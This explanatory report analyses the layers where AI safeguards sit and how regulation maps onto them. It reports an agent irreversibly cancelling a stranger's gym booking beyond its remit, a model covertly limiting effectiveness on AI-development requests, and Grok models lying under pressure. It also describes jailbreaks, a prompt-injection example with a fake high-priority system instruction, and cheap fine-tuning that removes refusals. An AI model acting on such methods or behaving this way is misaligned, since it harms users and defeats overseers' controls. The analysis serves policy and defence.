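# Where the safeguards of deployed AI systems sit, and where laws and procurement rules assume they sit

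## The five places where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard on an AI system is any measure that makes a harmful output or action less likely. Companies that run AI assistants use several at once. They train the model to refuse some requests, write standing instructions for it, screen its inputs and outputs, restrict the tools it can use, and decide who may have an account. Governments regulate these systems through export controls, the EU's AI Act, US state laws, purchasing terms and technical standards. Each of these rules depends on an assumption, often unstated, about where the safeguard sits. If the assumption is wrong, the rule can fail to cover the safeguard that reduces the risk.

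A safeguard can sit in any of five layers: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds), the system prompt, the classifiers, the tool permissions and the account controls.

### One request, from login to tool call

Suppose an engineer signs in to a hosted assistant and asks it to find and patch the security holes in a company web server.

The first place is the account, where the service checks who the customer is and what they may use before any text reaches the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists identity checks, tiers of access and staged releases among the usual controls. Account controls can also act long after the model has answered. The developer Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for at least 30 days because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only across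 many requests.

Next, the operator's software puts a system prompt before the engineer's message. The prompt contains standing instructions on tone, scope and what to avoid. The model receives both as text, and training teaches it to give the operator's part priority.

A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, then screens the request. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. The engineer's request might well trigger this switch. Other classifiers read the answer as the model writes it, and some, known as probes, read the model's internal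 states.

If the request gets through, the next safeguard is in the model's weights. Developers train models on examples of refusal and reward them for declining dangerous requests, so the model may refuse the engineer's request without any outside safeguard.

Even if the model agrees, it cannot patch anything itself, because it only produces output, here a proposed command. Software around the model, often called a harness, decides whether that command runs. The tools available to a model can be powerful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists web search, a hosted command line and control of a computer. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian user who asked an agent about moving up a gym-class waitlist. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo the cancellation.

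This order varies between deployments, and an agent on a long task repeats the last few steps many times, but the safeguards themselves are fairly standard. For example, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described refusal training, misuse protections, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### Model and system

Of the five layers, only the weights clearly belong to the AI model. The rest belong to the AI system. People use the two terms loosely, including in official texts. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and manually searched more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", but many of the model definitions were vague about where a model ends.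 Most of the regulatory definitions derive from a few OECD texts, and the OECD's description of a "model" changed between 2019 and 2024.

One proposal defines an AI model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. It defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. By this test, the small add-ons of extra trained weights that some developers attach to adjust a model are part of the model, but a system prompt is not, because it isn't trained.

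Classifiers are harder to place. Sun and colleagues count a trained filter as part of the model "in some cases" when they sort components, but treat filters as parts of the system when they discuss EU rules. Their own criterion probably settles most cases. Trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job alone. A free-standing classifier can work alone, so it is a second model inside the same system. A probe, which is useless without the main model's internal states, remains a borderline case.

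Company documents do not help much. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering.

### Who controls each layer, and what travels with a copy

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What outsiders can see | If someone copies the weights | On another company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
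| Weights | The developer, and anyone who holds a copy | About a day to restore an old version; longer to train a new one | Everything if the weights are public, otherwise only the behaviour | Stays, but the new holder can train it away | Stays |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the product | Hours | Little, unless someone publishes or leaks it | Gone | The customer building the product writes its own |
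| Classifiers | Whoever runs the service, often the developer | Weeks to retrain | Blocked requests, if the company shows them | Gone | Stays if the developer insists on it |
| Tool permissions | The deployer, for tools it connects; the developer, for tools it hosts | As fast as any software setting | Little | Gone | Mostly the deployer's choice |
| Account controls | The company that holds the account | Same day for a suspension | Published policies, seldom the enforcement | Gone | Split between cloud company and developer |

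The best public comparison of how quickly safeguards can be changed dates from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, whose weights it already had, and this took around 24 hours. Replacing a classifier takes longer than editing a prompt but less time than training a new model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

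Outsiders see very little of this. When the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wanted to compare ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the flattery episode, he relied on copies that someone had extracted with a prompt-leak attack. Fable 5 launched with a limit that was even harder to spot. Its system card disclosed that the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user (Willison, 2026). A user who got a poor answer could not have known whether a safeguard had caused it. Researchers protested, and Anthropic withdrew the covert part within days (Goldman, 2026).

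The five layers differ most in whether they survive copying. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights gets the refusal training but none of the other four layers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can rapidly undo even the refusal training.

A developer can attach conditions to a model that customers rent on another company's cloud. Anthropic states that its policies for its most capable models "follow the model" onto the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic. The developer still shares control with the cloud company. For Fable 5 and 5.1, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from Amazon's cloud business AWS, states that AWS stores the traffic, that AWS staff may review whatever the classifiers flag, and that none of it goes to the model's developer. The same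 page requires AWS to retain flagged traffic for OpenAI's models except the open-weight gpt-oss models, presumably because anyone who wants to avoid the monitoring can run those on their own hardware.

### What a layer is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system receives 1,000 harmful requests of one kind. Training makes the model decline 90% of them, which leaves 100. A classifier stops 95% of those, so five of the original 1,000 get through, or 0.5%. Without the classifier, all 100 get through, or 10%, which is twenty times as many even though the model's weights are unchanged.

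The calculation assumes that the classifier catches 95% of the 100 requests that the model failed to decline. Testing the classifier by itself measures its catch rate on harmful requests in general. The two rates match only if the layers fail independently, meaning that requests that slip past the model are no more likely than other harmful requests to slip past the classifier. Advice to stack safeguards often omits this condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

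For two layers that judge the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ on their own, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With miss rates of 10% and 5%, zero correlation gives the 0.5% above, and a correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%. The worst case here is a correlation of roughly 0.69, when every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, and 5% get through. Even then the classifier halves the share of requests that get through, from 10% to 5%, so a second layer with correlated failures can still be worth having, though it helps far less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

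*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between safeguards' misses on 1,119 actions proposed for AI agents, 560 of which a gate should block. Some of the gates were AI judges, which count as classifiers here. Another was a list of 174 text-matching rules, a simple form of tool permission. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should be blocked, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule list missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%, and 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

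The multiplication held for two unlike mechanisms but failed badly for two similar ones. This is decent evidence for mixing kinds of layer, but a major limitation is that nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule list missed 52.9% of a set of cases from a domain the rules did not target.

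Safeguards can be expected to share some failures because some requests are hard to judge, and a disguise that fools the model may also fool a classifier built from a similar model. Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the method, so the cause remains fairly uncertain. Attackers also search for requests that get past every safeguard at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on two older open-weight models. Where the data were good enough to tell, they found that combining the scores of safeguards tested one at a time underestimated how much got through the assembled stack.

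### Three ways a rule can miss

A rule can assign a duty to someone who does not control the layer where the safeguard sits. A cloud customer cannot retrain a classifier that belongs to the developer, and the developer of a downloadable model cannot rewrite a stranger's system prompt. A Shanghai court had to decide who was responsible in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the explicit content was an inherent ability of the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at their changes to the system prompt, the safety settings and the design of the app. In this case, the people held liable did control the relevant layers.

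A rule can also have a trigger that stays still while the layer moves. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote and retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, and in its own testing the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The product kept its name. A legal duty that begins with the release of a new model, or with the amount of computing power spent on training, would not have registered the change. (In this case the company announced it and explained it at length. Nothing about such a trigger would make the next company do so.)

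The remaining error is to test one layer when another provides the protection. Lu and Bengio describe evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which testers switched off the provider's cybersecurity classifiers to measure the most an agent could do. This is a sound way to study the model's abilities but a poor guide to what a customer could get from the finished product. The opposite error is to test the hosted product and apply the result to weights that anyone can download. Testing the right layer by itself can also mislead. Yang added a pack of rules that cut the rule list's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

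A remedy can also sit in a different place from the problem it is meant to fix. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures and new rights for users, all of which were changes to the system. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether the disputed data still shaped the model's weights.

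## Safeguards trained into the weights

A developer can build safety into a model's weights in two main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests that it could fulfil. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text the model learns from, so that it never acquires the ability. The difference may matter little to someone using a hosted assistant, but it matters a lot for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because it is much easier to remove a model's refusals than to teach it the missing knowledge.

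### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. Any knowledge that improves the predictions can end up in the weights, including organic chemistry and how malware works. At this stage the model has no particular tendency to refuse. It continues a question about explosives with whatever text would probably come next.

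Refusals come from later rounds of training, called post-training. The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods, which developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example requests with good responses, some of them refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. In newer methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI system does much of the judging by grading answers against written principles.

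Post-training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. It makes a refusal the most probable response to requests that resemble the training examples. Anyone who can shift the probabilities back can still get the answer the model would otherwise have given. A jailbreak does this with words, for example by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time, although training against attacks was improving.

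An attacker can also overcome these safeguards by training the model further. This changes the weights, so the effect lasts, and the altered model answers harmful requests without a clever prompt.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Many developers say they filter their training data, but few say how. The fullest public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the data to try to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

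The filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a list of suspicious vocabulary, and any document with at least two of them went to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents never needed the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. On a biology test that gave them no answer options to compare, they did no better than chance.

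Removing whole documents from the training data also discards useful material, since a textbook may contain only a few worrying paragraphs. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, but 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards and the trend may not hold for larger models.

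A model may be able to learn to refuse dangerous requests even if the knowledge they ask for was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't become noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary questions. They suspect this is because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is fairly easy. But the model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

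A developer can use both methods on the same model. The main drawback of filtering is that it takes knowledge away from all users. The Frontier Model Forum points out that research on pathogens also helps a model assist with vaccines. It adds that a model may still work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts.

### What further training does to refusals

People download open-weight models largely to train them further, usually for ordinary reasons such as adapting them to a company's documents. Anyone can also train away the models' refusals. Earlier studies showed this on a small scale, but they used different attacks and measures. Defences that looked strong in one study often failed in the next.

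*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, most of which involve further training. It scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It excluded any result where the model's general-knowledge score fell by more than 10%. This is sensible, since a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its abilities is not much use to an attacker.

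All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most damaging attack. Those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct already had weak safeguards before tampering, when it scored 0.64, and it scored 0.90 afterwards. The much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct was no more resistant, reaching 0.93 after further training on only 64 harmful examples.

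Five of the models had extra protection meant to withstand this treatment, and it mostly failed. One defence left the worst-case score at 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without it. Another lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues got one defence to work well against a deliberately weakened attack, reducing one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. No setting they tried for that defence got the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

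These are mostly small models, but OpenAI got a similar result with a much larger one of its own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that additional training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while the model kept its performance on difficult science questions. The normal version had scored zero on one set of biological-threat questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI also tried to improve the model's biology and hacking skills, and for the project as a whole it assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars of computing time. Removing the refusals alone probably costs far less, given the effect of just 64 examples on Llama.

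Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers trained three models on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The models' harmfulness rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. When the researchers pruned some weights before this training, harmfulness ended up between 0.04 and 0.15, so the damage isn't inevitable. Still, a company that adapts a model for customer service could weaken its refusals without noticing, and the developer's published test results would no longer apply to the product.

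These scores need some care, because a model that refuses less does not necessarily do more harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that further-trained models complied with risky requests more often than they produced harmful content, since some of their answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models with every defence lost a substantial share of their refusals after harmful training, yet a keyword-based measure of harm sometimes improved. The researchers attributed this to the crudeness of keyword matching and relied on other measures. A fall in refusals is good evidence that the safeguard has gone, but how much harm follows depends on what the model is able to tell people, which filtering is meant to limit.

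### How well filtering holds up

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The models resisted the attack through 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences added in post-training had failed within several hundred steps at most. Training on harmless text quickly undid the post-training defence they used for comparison, but did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

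The attack took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost very roughly $100 to rent. Anyone who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. The biology text they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That seems plausible to me for a lone amateur but much less so for a state, and nobody has measured how much of an obstacle the data would be.

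Rathi and Radford ran a similar comparison with unlearning, a technique meant to erase knowledge after training. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability to their token-filtered model as to the unlearned one.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model will probably still learn a fact that appears in a thousand documents if five hundred of them are removed. But a developer could describe either approach as "filtering", so a regulator or customer learns very little from the word alone. O'Brien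 and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing facts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A post-training defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. That may not add much danger if the user could have run the same search, though a model that can explain a difficult paper is presumably more helpful than the paper alone.

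On a hosted service, the developer could put the same weakness to use by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights and giving verified researchers access to it through a separate database.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical facts come from a small set of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering won't prevent a capable model from learning to write a deceptive email.

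### What a developer can promise about downloaded weights

Of the five layers, only the weights necessarily come with a download, because the model can't run without them. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, and a careful hosting company may use it, but anyone running the model privately can leave it out.

A developer that releases a model's weights can say how the released version behaved in tests and what it removed from the training data. It can't honestly promise that other people's copies will keep refusing, and it can't fix a flaw in all of them or cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. AISI warns that people can remove the safeguards "quickly and cheaply" and that harmful abilities can spread irreversibly. Removing the safeguards also takes so little computing power that it could easily fall below a legal threshold based on the compute used to modify a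 model, like the one under the EU AI Act.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" danger threshold in biology and cybersecurity even after its own staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, and that other open-weight models were already about as capable in biology on most tests. This is a much better assurance than a refusal rate because it still holds after someone removes the model's refusals.

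This approach depends on no attacker doing better than OpenAI's team did in 2025, and such tests can only show a minimum for how dangerous a model could become. It also works only while the model is weak enough to pass. If the modified model crosses the threshold, the developer has to remove the dangerous ability more thoroughly, keep the weights private or accept the risk.

Open-weight models are getting closer to that point. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before its weights were due to become public. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber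 Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to remove them.

The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average in the same simulation, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so an ordinary attacker might well find the weaker open model more useful. Government agencies that buy open-weight models to run themselves would have to supply most of the system-level safeguards that these models lack.

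### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that refusals might be the wrong place to look for safety, even if they were impossible to remove. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. The model has only the information the user gives it, and a malicious user will leave out the incriminating part. The model then receives the same text from honest and malicious users, so it must either help both or refuse both. Better training can't supply the missing information, and the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model, and they criticise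 policymakers for looking for a level of training compute above which a model becomes risky.

Engineers in older fields would find much of this familiar. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that works in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the priority is to limit the force it can use on frail people, while in the factory it may be to make sure that maintenance staff can switch it off. Car makers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will be used, but they then have to analyse every possible use. This is difficult even for an electric motor, according to the paper, and a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses.

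Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agrees with many of their points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings. O'Keefe also argues that choosing between them takes careful judgement and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse, and they allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual abuse material involving children. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They added that refusing to produce any nudity is still a worthwhile trade-off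 for many developers.

That concedes quite a lot. A model doesn't need to know the context if refusing everyone costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Let p be the share of people sending a given request who would misuse the answer, H the harm that a refusal prevents in each such case, and B the benefit that each honest user loses. Refusing is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)B.

Missing context means that the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. It doesn't follow that the inequality never holds.

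A phishing email might ask an employee to open a link before a project deadline. Its text could have come from a real manager, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such request in 1,000 is malicious and that refusing it prevents harm 100 times as large as the benefit to an honest user. Refusing all 1,000 requests would prevent harm equal to 100 users' benefit but deny that benefit to 999 honest users, so the model should write the email. The harm prevented may be even smaller, since a scammer can write a plausible email without AI. Email scanners and lists of malicious links are better defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

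Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this case, but an agent that researches the target, writes the email and builds the fake login page has most of the context that a chatbot lacks, so it has good grounds to refuse. A careful attacker can still divide the work between separate sessions or accounts, which is a reason to monitor whole accounts as well as single requests. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this.

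The model should, however, refuse to give complete laboratory instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, even without further context. Very few people have a legitimate need for them, and those who do can usually get them elsewhere. If p is still one in 1,000 but the harm is a million times the benefit, pH is 1,000B. O'Keefe's "sometimes" clearly covers this case.

Narayanan and Kapoor had two answers to the pathogen example. The first was that the information is already online and the hard part is the laboratory work. That answer is weaker now, since AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The second, which holds up better, was that someone making a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions, such as why a cell culture keeps dying, and a model that refused all of those would be useless to biologists. If only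 one such question in ten million comes from a would-be attacker, pH falls back to 0.1B even with the same enormous harm. The model should answer the cell culture question and refuse to give full instructions for making a pathogen, and the difficult cases lie in between.

For an open-weight model, H also depends on whether the safeguard is still there. Once an attacker has trained the refusals away, they prevent nothing, however well the developer chose what to refuse. Filtering could still prevent some of the harm in the pathogen case, because the attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and either train it back in or supply it in the prompt. Filtering would not prevent the phishing email, because any model that can write a polite reminder can write that email too.

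## Safeguards written into the system prompt

A company can change how its assistant behaves by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. An unofficial copy of one such prompt, Mintlify's *Grok 4.1*, contains a rule against helping users who are clearly trying to commit crimes and a line giving system messages precedence over user messages.

A safeguard in the system prompt works only if the model has learned to follow it. The prompt is just more text for the model to read, and it cannot itself block a forbidden answer.

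### How models learn to rank instructions

Software labels each message with its source, such as the system, the user or a tool. In post-training, developers give the model examples of conflicting messages from these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes common attacks as failures to follow this ranking. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the system's safety rules. In a prompt injection, text that a tool returns, such as a web page, overrides what the user asked for.

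*HIPO* (2026) describes a training method that treats the ranking as a constraint. If U measures how useful an answer is to the user and C measures how well it complies with the system prompt, training tries to

maximise E[U] subject to E[C] ≥ c,

where c is the required level of compliance and E is an average over the training examples. The penalty for breaking the system's rules adjusts as training goes on. This should be stricter than adding the two scores together with fixed weights, because extra usefulness can't make up for too little compliance. But an average says little about the one message an attacker has spent all afternoon writing.

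The reward can also be wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user's instructions conflicted, AI judges tended to rate answers higher if they followed the user and broke the system prompt. A developer that relied on such a judge could train a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

In one example from *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to rank instructions, the system message contains a secret PIN. The attacker writes text that looks like a system instruction, gives it a "priority" of 1000, and demands a summary that includes the original system message. Conventional software would keep the PIN somewhere the attacker's text couldn't reach. Here the PIN and the attack are in the same input, and the model has to treat the priority number as mere text from the attacker.

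Models are supposed to put the system prompt ahead of the user's request, but they often don't. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models frequently ignored this ranking, sometimes in favour of habits such as writing longer answers, yet readily complied with text that claimed authority or expertise. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give too much weight to the user's request internally.

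Clearer wording may help less than one would hope. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts affect a model's general readiness to refuse (response bias) more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). A prompt that mostly makes a model readier to refuse will block more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

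### How well models obey under pressure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published some useful figures on its Grok models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes adding an instruction to be honest to the system prompt. The company tested honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put the model in situations where lying would be advantageous. Testers also asked for the model's beliefs in a separate, neutral setting. They counted a lie when the model had consistent beliefs and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicted them.

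Grok 4 lied on 43% of the MASK questions, apparently with the honesty instruction in place. xAI reported that the instruction reduced lying but did not publish the rate without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The test may also slightly understate how well the instruction works. MASK uses its own system prompts, so some of the pressure to lie may have had the same priority as the honesty instruction.

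By April 2026 the figure had fallen to 27% for Grok 4.20, on a modified version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model may have become more honest because it had become better at following instructions. An automated audit in the same card shows the drawback of following instructions. A testing tool built detailed scenarios that pressed the model to help with misuse while acting as an agent. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 18% of them, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse.

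xAI attributed this vulnerability to the model's improved obedience to system prompts. The older Grok 4 scored 16% in both conditions, and Grok 4.1 actually went from 24% down to 20% with the hostile prompt. The card doesn't give the number of scenarios, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the jump for Grok 4.20 is hard to dismiss. Training a model to obey its system prompt protects the operator from users. It offers no protection from the operator, or from anyone else who can edit the prompt.

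### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI runs a version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt. In a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

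xAI reversed the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had circumvented its code review for prompts, and it promised further checks on employees' edits. It also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. This was the second such incident in months, since xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

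On 8 July Grok published posts praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic tropes. xAI deleted them and revised the prompts within days, according to Particle.news' *xAI Debuts Grok 4 After Antisemitic Backlash, Bolsters Hate-Speech Safeguards*. Musk acknowledged that the system prompt had made Grok too compliant with users. By 12 July a postmortem from Grok's account had attributed the behaviour to several lines in the system prompt, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) pointed out that these lines were missing from the prompts xAI had published on GitHub.

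Willison also quoted a good objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it was credulous to blame the prompt edit alone. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if it could do that to Grok, xAI must have been laxer about the safety of the model itself. He is probably at least partly right. In its August 2025 model card, xAI conceded that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to facilitate serious crimes and were easy to hijack with injected instructions. The edit may well have set off the posts, but better refusal training would have reduced its effect.

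### How much xAI left to the prompt

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The card that followed in August gave the system prompt much of the credit for the model's refusals. xAI wrote that including its refusal policy there "greatly reduces" the rate at which Grok answered harmful requests, and that a warning about jailbreaks helped against common attacks. With these safeguards, the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests.

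The company also used filters to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It considered enforcing the refusal policy sufficient for hacking. Its main safeguard against deception and political bias was an instruction in the system prompt.

The Grok 4 model card doesn't report how often the model answered harmful requests without the system prompt, so readers can't work out exactly how much training, the prompt and the filters each reduce harmful answers. According to the card, reasoning about the written policy made refusals more precise. That would mean the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the card doesn't report how often it wrongly refused harmless requests.

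Later model cards emphasize training more. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on examples of correct refusals, along with input filters and a fixed reminder of the safety policy at the start of the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the underlying model answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, depending on the version. By Grok 4.20, xAI was training the model to reason about the refusal policy, then applying reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. On the same measure as Grok 4.1, this model answered almost no harmful chat requests, even when the system prompt contained a jailbreak.

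Grok 4.20 did worse as an agent. On AgentDojo, which tests whether injected instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI doesn't explain the difference. Grok 4's prompt may have contained a warning that was absent from the later test. If so, the two figures describe different sets of safeguards. A customer comparing the model cards could easily think the figures show how the model changed.

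### The AlienChat convictions

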